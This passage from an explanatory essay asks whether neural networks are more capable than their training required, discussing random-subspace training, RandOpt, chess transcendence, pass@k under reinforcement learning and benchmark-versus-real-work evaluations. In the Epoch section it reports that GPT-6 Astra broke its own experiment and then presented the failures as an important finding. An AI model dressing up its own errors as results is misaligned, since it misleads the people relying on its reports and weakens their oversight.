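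The simplest example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. This imposes ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. Training restricted to nine random directions fails, but with ten it succeeds. For the same reason, a random line in three-dimensional space almost never hits another line but almost always hits a plane. In general, a random d-dimensional slice will meet a flat set of s dimensions if d + s is at least the total number of dimensions.

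The set of networks below a given loss is not a flat sheet, and a slice may miss it because it is small or far away. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* explains the sharp threshold in these cases by how large the set looks from the starting point. It compares this to looking into the night sky in a random direction, where the chance of seeing the moon is greater the closer one is to it. To make this exact, the researchers projected the low-loss set onto a sphere around the starting weights and measured its "local angular dimension", which plays the part of s. The threshold is then

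d\* = D − (local angular dimension),

where D is the number of weights. According to a result called Gordon's escape theorem, a random slice with noticeably fewer dimensions than this almost certainly misses the set. For sets of a suitable shape, one with noticeably more almost certainly hits it.

When the loss is shaped like a bowl, a direction counts towards the angular dimension by roughly

r² / (R² + r²),

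where r is how far the low-loss set extends in that direction and R is the distance from the starting weights to the centre. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, and r is ten times R in half of them and a tenth of R in the other half. The first 500 count for about 0.99 each and the rest for about 0.01, so the angular dimension is about 500 and training needs about 500 random directions. A lower target loss makes every r smaller and so raises the threshold. A better starting point makes R smaller and lowers it. In the experiments, four to 16 steps of ordinary training before the restriction began were enough to reduce the number of directions needed for high accuracy.

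Li and colleagues counted a network as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. For random labels, which no network can predict on new images, they measured performance by accuracy on the training set.

| Task | Weights | Random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk | 166,673 | 700 |
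| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |

The number of directions depends far more on the task than on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks for reading digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of directions varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every additional weight added a dimension to the set of solutions. This result undermines any version of premise 3 that relies on the raw number of weights, and agrees with the finding that the learning coefficient can be far below half that number. However, Li and colleagues caution that they measured the dimension of the solution set, not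 its volume.

The random-label experiment tests premise 2. The network that needed 190,000 directions to memorise 50,000 random labels needed only about 750 to learn the real ones. Memorising the real labels would presumably take about as many directions as memorising random ones, so 750 are too few. The solutions that training finds with 750 directions also work on new images, so in this case the easy way to pass is also the more capable one.

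Memorising random labels took fewer directions per label when there were more of them, falling from 18 per label for 5,000 labels to 3.8 for all 50,000. Uber's account of the work suggests that the network builds a mechanism for memorising and then reuses it.

The directions also give an upper bound on the information in a solution. Anyone who has the random seed can rebuild the digit reader from 750 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,000 bits, far fewer than the 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M. The two figures are for different models and tasks, and they also use different criteria. Any network that performs nearly as well as usual counts in the subspace method, while the local volume includes only networks that reproduce one particular network's behaviour.

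A count of random directions also overstates how many directions training uses. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, 20 to 60 directions taken from the path of an earlier, unrestricted training run were enough to match that run's accuracy. Those directions already contain much of what the earlier run learned, so this doesn't mean that the task itself requires only 20 to 60 numbers.

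### Adapting large models with a handful of numbers

Training that starts from a pretrained language model starts much closer to a good solution. The 13-number add-on that Morris and colleagues trained is a version of the random-subspace method. It finds the few dominant directions of each of the model's weight matrices and freezes them. It changes each matrix only by recombining those directions according to a few fixed random patterns, and training sets the strength of each pattern. All the matrices can share the same strengths, so training can adjust as few as one number in total. The smallest standard add-on for the same 7-billion-weight model has about 2.5 million adjustable numbers, and a more compact variant has 196, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

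On school-level word problems, adjusting a single number raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Adjusting 120 numbers produced 95% of the improvement from training all of the model's weights. Within the same family of models, larger ones needed fewer numbers to nearly match full training. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful for many tasks.

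Morris and colleagues tested only mathematical tasks, and their results varied between model families. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. (The next section covers whether fine-tuning creates an ability or reveals one.)

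So small a change can't store many answers, which makes it possible to prove that the improvement extends to new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of add-on to calculate guarantees of this sort. In a simple version, if b bits describe the change and there are n training problems, then with 95% confidence the accuracy on new problems from the same source is at most

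√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

below the accuracy on the training problems. With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about ten percentage points. With 2.5 million numbers of 16 bits each, the formula gives a gap far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Weak selection can thus be a reason to *expect* ability beyond the training examples, because the change is too small to have memorised them.

### Guessing near pretrained weights

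Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes random guesses near pretrained weights. They usually made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scored each on 200 examples of the task, and answered new questions by a vote among the best 50. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 supplies log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits, and choosing a set of 50 supplies about 400 bits. Both are negligible next to the billions of bits that pretraining can supply.

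Gan and Isola define the *solution density* as the share of random changes that raise a model's score by at least some margin. They measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. In the smallest model, almost none of the altered copies matched or beat the original on the word problems, and 8% did on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In the largest model, the figures were 64% and 60%, so selecting a copy at least as good as the original takes less than one bit of information.

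These percentages can be high even if no copy is much better than the original. If random changes raised the score slightly as often as they lowered it, about half the copies would match or beat the original. The share of copies that improved by a set margin, such as 5%, is more informative, and it also rose steadily with model size.

Pretraining is essential for RandOpt. It scored close to zero when it started from random weights, whatever the size of the model, and it didn't improve GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, which they tested on straight lines. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights produced nothing useful. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some of the altered copies continued the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already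 nearly perfect, so there was nothing left to gain. Variety in the training data therefore seems to help put useful alternatives near the pretrained weights, though Gan and Isola don't claim to know exactly why this happens in language models.

### How good is the best guess?

With 50 votes per question, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation, but the reinforcement-learning models answered each question only once. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, point out how much accuracy RandOpt loses without the vote. The table gives Gan and Isola's results, in per cent, for a model with 1.5 billion weights. PPO and GRPO are two common reinforcement-learning methods.

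| Method | Word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 58.8 | 43.2 |
| Original model, majority vote | 69.1 | 50.0 |
| PPO, one answer | 71.6 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, one answer | 72.1 | 54.1 |
| Best of 5,000 copies, one answer | 67.9 | 48.5 |
| RandOpt, vote of 50 copies | 76.4 | 59.7 |

The single best copy is the fairest test of how common better networks are. It gained nine percentage points on the word problems from only 12.3 bits of selection, but it did worse than either kind of reinforcement learning. Part of RandOpt's improvement also came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. For a 3-billion-weight model, Gan and Isola found that RandOpt got an extra 19.0% of the word problems right by fixing the format and 12.3% by correcting a wrong answer.

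Choosing the copies with the highest scores partly selects for luck. Suppose 5,000 copies all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors. On a test of 200 questions, the luckiest would score a little over 80%. Cendra and colleagues saw this effect in a run with 200 candidate models. Among the top candidates, scores on the selection questions rose to 88%, while accuracy on the final test stayed at about 68%. In their own runs of RandOpt with 1,000 guesses, the best single copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model gained about five points on the word problems and nothing on the competition problems.

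### Are the better networks really there?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains but doubt the explanation for them. A language model scores every possible next token, and in these experiments it picked the highest-scoring one. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" of the model by adding a fixed random number to each token's score, using different numbers for each copy. They then selected the best copies and had them vote, as in RandOpt.

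On competition problems, the original 7-billion-weight model was right 63.3% of the time. Changing the weights raised this to 74.7%, and changing only the scores raised it to 81.3% with the same number of guesses. When both methods had 5,000 guesses, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better in three of the other six. Sampling answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote, without any selection, reached 77.7%. (Gan and Isola had found voting alone much less effective.) Selection did improve results for weaker models, whose samples were less reliable.

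Dufour and colleagues also found that a linear approximation, which treats each weight change as a small shift in the token scores, predicted 89.7% of the cases where an altered copy chose a different token. So the copies seem to differ from the original mainly in small preferences between tokens, and hardly at all in how they reason. In a separate test on a vision model with 6.7 billion weights, random weight changes improved accuracy under difficult conditions by at most one point, even after the researchers fitted a new classifier to each copy.

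This makes RandOpt's headline scores weak evidence that more capable networks are common near pretrained weights, since much of the gain comes from asking a slightly varied model many times. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism doesn't rule out useful structure among the weights. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density in models with up to 32 billion. Voting also can't explain why a single altered copy does better than the original.

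Even if better copies are common, they don't directly contradict the surplus argument, which is about networks with the same training score. For a pretrained model, that score is its loss on text. Pretraining has already pushed this loss down, so a random change will usually raise it at least slightly. The copies that improve most at one task also tend to get worse at others, and a model that is better at arithmetic but worse at chemistry may have no more surplus capability overall.

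As with the 13-number add-on, though, the number of bits needed to specify an ability depends on what the network can already do. Any estimate of how fast volume shrinks therefore has to be tied to a particular region of parameter space.

Larger improvements still seem to be rare, even near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola found that the gains levelled off as they added guesses, and they suspect that further gains may require searching farther from those weights. Cendra and colleagues replaced random guessing with a search that uses earlier results to choose the next candidate. On Countdown, one of ten runs with a 3-billion-weight model found a copy that was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the original model and an average of 18.9% for the best single copy from RandOpt. Later searches, including some in the same 64 random directions, did not find that region again.

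## Large trained models: where capability and score come apart

Nobody can sample random networks until one matches a large language model's training loss, so researchers can't test premise 1 directly at that scale. But they can check whether a large model outperforms the people who wrote its training data, whether its usual test score understates what it can do, and whether two models with the same score are equally capable.

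### Text can be harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that language models aren't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote their training text. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying 6,841 by 7,919 on paper to get 54,173,879. But a model that has read only "54,173,879" must factor it to predict "6,841" reliably. There are 1,061 four-digit primes, so a model that knows them all but can't factor loses up to about 10 bits on the first prime, while a model that can factor loses almost nothing. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is hard for a similar reason, because the researchers got the numbers from an experiment and the model has to guess them.

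Text prediction is therefore not capped at human ability. Even if the surplus argument is sound, a network only as capable as its task required could be far more capable than any human, provided training required a nearly perfect score.

Training stops well short of perfection, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't determine which abilities a model will have when it stops. Lists of factored numbers are rare, so learning to factor would hardly change the average loss, and premise 4 gives a reason to doubt that training would find a method. Having a hard task also doesn't make a learner good at it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are, on one level of description, predictors of their next sensory input. People have only human abilities, even though greater abilities would help them predict better.

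### Does human supervision put a floor under error?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that learning from people does impose a limit. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- Everything the learner finds out about the right answers comes through people.
- Training eventually finds the best possible match to what people say.
- Any such match has an error rate at least γ above the lowest achievable, where γ is greater than zero.

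It follows that the learner's error stays at least γ above the minimum, however large the network and however much data it has.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, so it matters when it holds. It clearly holds when people can't tell two cases apart. Suppose they approve every proof in a batch, although 30% of the proofs have a subtle gap. A learner with no other information can't tell which proofs are faulty, and if it calls them all sound, it will be wrong about 30% of the batch.

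In one experiment, a scoring model trained on human preferences chose the correct solution to school-level word problems over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Giving half the weight to a second signal, which indicated whether the final answer was right, raised this to 98.3%, and giving it three-quarters raised it to 100%. The second signal was in effect the answer key, so it was bound to help. In the experiments on ordinary preference data, every reported accuracy was below 50%, with or without the extra signal. That is worse than chance, so those results are poor evidence for a floor.

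The theorem concerns the information available to training, which is one half of premise 4. It limits surplus capability only where the first assumption holds, and developers can easily break that assumption by letting a model run programs or by checking its answers automatically. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that the floor disappears if such signals supply the missing information. The paper also counts random mistakes by human labellers as a cause of the floor, but a learner can often average those out.

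### Chess models that outplay their data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, whose database for the period held about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and were never given a board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

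How well the models played depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At temperature τ, the model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

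At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement works like a majority vote. Suppose that every player finds the good move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these players exactly also finds the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the good move, because no single bad move is as common. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect copy can't beat the best player at temperature 1. At a lower temperature it can, if the players' mistakes differ enough.

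In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move, but the gain was much larger in a few positions, where a blunder would presumably have greatly reduced the chance of winning.

A vote doesn't correct mistakes that most players share, which may be why the third model failed to improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random errors. In common positions, the stronger group's moves also varied less, so a vote had less to correct.

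This is a clear case of surplus capability that premise 2 can't rule out. The stronger and weaker players have the same weights, so they occupy the same volume of parameter space. Lowering the temperature improves play, much as a request to imitate Magnus Carlsen might. But Zhang and colleagues stress that the method only removes errors, so their experiment isn't evidence that a model can find ideas that none of the players it learned from had.

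### Solving problems that people had not solved

Newer models have found such ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. An OpenAI model also proved a major result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. A computer checked the proof, and *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that a panel of physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the checked version.

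Nobody had written these solutions down, so the models are not limited to what the people who wrote the training text knew. This doesn't show that the models are much more capable than their training required, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, often with mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A network only as capable as those problems required would already be a very good mathematician. The automatic checks also break the first assumption of Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem, because they provide information that doesn't come from human judgement.

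The new proofs demonstrate some surplus. The solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, so a model that finds it must be using methods that work beyond its training examples, like the network that adds unseen numbers by carrying. This counts against the idea that the models have only stored answers. But proving a new theorem is close to what training rewarded. If training on mathematics alone also made a model good at running a business, that would be stronger evidence against the surplus argument.

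### What 256 attempts bring out

A test usually gives a model one attempt at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured what happens with many. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

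chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, that problem adds almost nothing to the model's single-attempt score, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems, then tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

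| Stage of training | Training problems: one attempt | Training problems: 256 attempts | New problems: one attempt | New problems: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the ordinary score on new problems but slightly reduced the number that the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On one benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-weight model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, the original 7-billion-weight model solved 23 at least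 once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses could in principle explain this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, the researchers read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. In a smaller check on the AIME, the original model had also usually reasoned correctly at least once. Guessing is much harder on programming tests, since a program has to pass every test.

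The original model's ordinary score therefore greatly understated its ability. It solved 10% of the new problems on one attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. But the 69% overstates what a user could get from the model alone, because somebody has to recognise the right answer. Picking one correct attempt out of 256 takes 8 bits of information, which the answer key supplied here. In practice, a programmer can get that information from a good set of tests, but a mathematician may have no way to check the answers.

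These results weaken the inference from an ordinary test score to a model's capability. They don't directly contradict premise 2, which concerns networks with the same *training* score. The original model's training score was its loss on text, and predicting text well may require assigning a small probability to a correct solution, alongside many wrong ones.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability or reveal it?

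Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. As further evidence, they found that on two AIME problems, the original model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the more probable of its own. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so it seemed to add methods that the original model lacked.

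This fits the earlier finding that very small changes to pretrained weights can greatly improve a model's score. If reinforcement learning mostly reveals ability the model already has, it doesn't need to add many bits of information.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method struggles to go further. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and then gives each attempt a weight of

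(reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successes get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so training makes the successful solutions more likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero (the formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts will fail all eight about 97% of the time.

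Cai and colleagues therefore found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this in three rounds. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the method raised the average success rate within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 cases that they could solve before.

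The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods, which would agree with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model. The experiment therefore does not show that reinforcement learning alone creates new ability. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 solved 15.2% of one test on the first attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Test conditions may have hidden some of the reasoning model's ability from the start.

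A different reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped too early. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and others, which found that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. Yue and colleagues leave this possibility open. In their own run, more training steps reduced the success rate within 256 attempts, but giving the model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of eight improved its results slightly when it had many attempts at the test. The length of training is therefore probably not the only thing that matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning also had mixed effects in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. On the 2025 AIME, it tripled one model's success rate within 256 attempts, from 12.2% to 36.7%, but it halved another's, from 20% to 10%. (Random guessing could account for much of the lower figures.)

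According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability.

The difference between creating an ability and revealing one is partly a matter of degree. If the correct solutions to a problem have a combined probability of 2⁻⁸ under the original model, 8 bits of selection are enough to find one, and it makes sense to say that training revealed an ability. If their combined probability is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, no feasible number of attempts would find one, even if each step is fairly likely under the model, so it would be misleading to say that the model "already had" the solution. Tests with 256 attempts can't distinguish an ability that is 20 bits away from one that is 150 bits away.

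Knowing whether reinforcement learning reveals ability or creates it might not settle the surplus argument. If it reveals ability, pretrained models can do much more than their ordinary test scores suggest. If it creates ability by rewarding it, the models may still be only about as capable as their training required.

### Benchmark scores and practical work

A high score on benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a model can do practical work, and two models with similar scores can have different strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch also tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

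In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models in this way. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leaders in an earlier round in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index was therefore a fair guide to how the two models compared on average, but not to whether either could do the work.

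The failures in October were the kind that benchmarks with fixed answers can easily miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

A tie on so few tasks could be partly luck. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the tasks have equal weight, getting full marks instead of zero on two of them raises the average by 18 points. A high overall ranking can also hide a weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra,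 ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Comparisons like these can't test premise 1, because the models are not random draws from the same set of networks. Different companies built them, presumably with different designs and data, and models that tie on a benchmark index may have had different training losses. The repeated fine-tuning of BERT was a better test in this respect because the copies learned from the same data, and they still differed on new tasks.

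If anything, Epoch's results offer some support for the surplus argument. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, and one is that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Such a model would do better on the kinds of task its training rewarded than on others. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, shows a similar gap. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for the earlier Fable 5. That is still low, but the best system achieved only 2.5% when the index first appeared, so the limit on models' practical work is not fixed.

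### More capable at what?

When models have uneven results like these, which one is more capable overall depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each ability. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in writing, and another scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, both average 75. Counting mathematics twice puts the first model ahead, 80 to 73, while counting writing twice puts the second ahead, 77 to 70.

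Among real models, too, the one with the highest overall score may not be the best in every field. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues chose the fields in GDPx by where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, and left out government and real estate. That is reasonable for their purpose, but another purpose would require different fields, and a different model might score highest.

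*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argues that no single number can summarise this without an arbitrary choice of weights. Human abilities come in familiar combinations. For example, someone who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always notice that an experiment has failed to run. AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses in less familiar ways, so a system isn't necessarily weak in general because it makes an obvious blunder, or strong in general because it gets an excellent score on one kind of test. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz, described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

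A single scale can still be useful. If abilities usually improve together, an average will predict most of them fairly well, and the October tie at Epoch is a small example of this. The prediction is likely to be worst for unusual abilities and for models with unusual training.

Premise 2 of the surplus argument therefore needs to specify an ability. The share of passing networks that can also factor large numbers is a definite quantity, even if nobody can measure it, but the share that are "more capable" is undefined until one chooses a scale. The calculation that gave an average surplus of 1/(2^b − 1) units assumed a scale on which each unit requires the same number of bits. Real abilities have no common unit, and the number of bits they require varies from one network to another.
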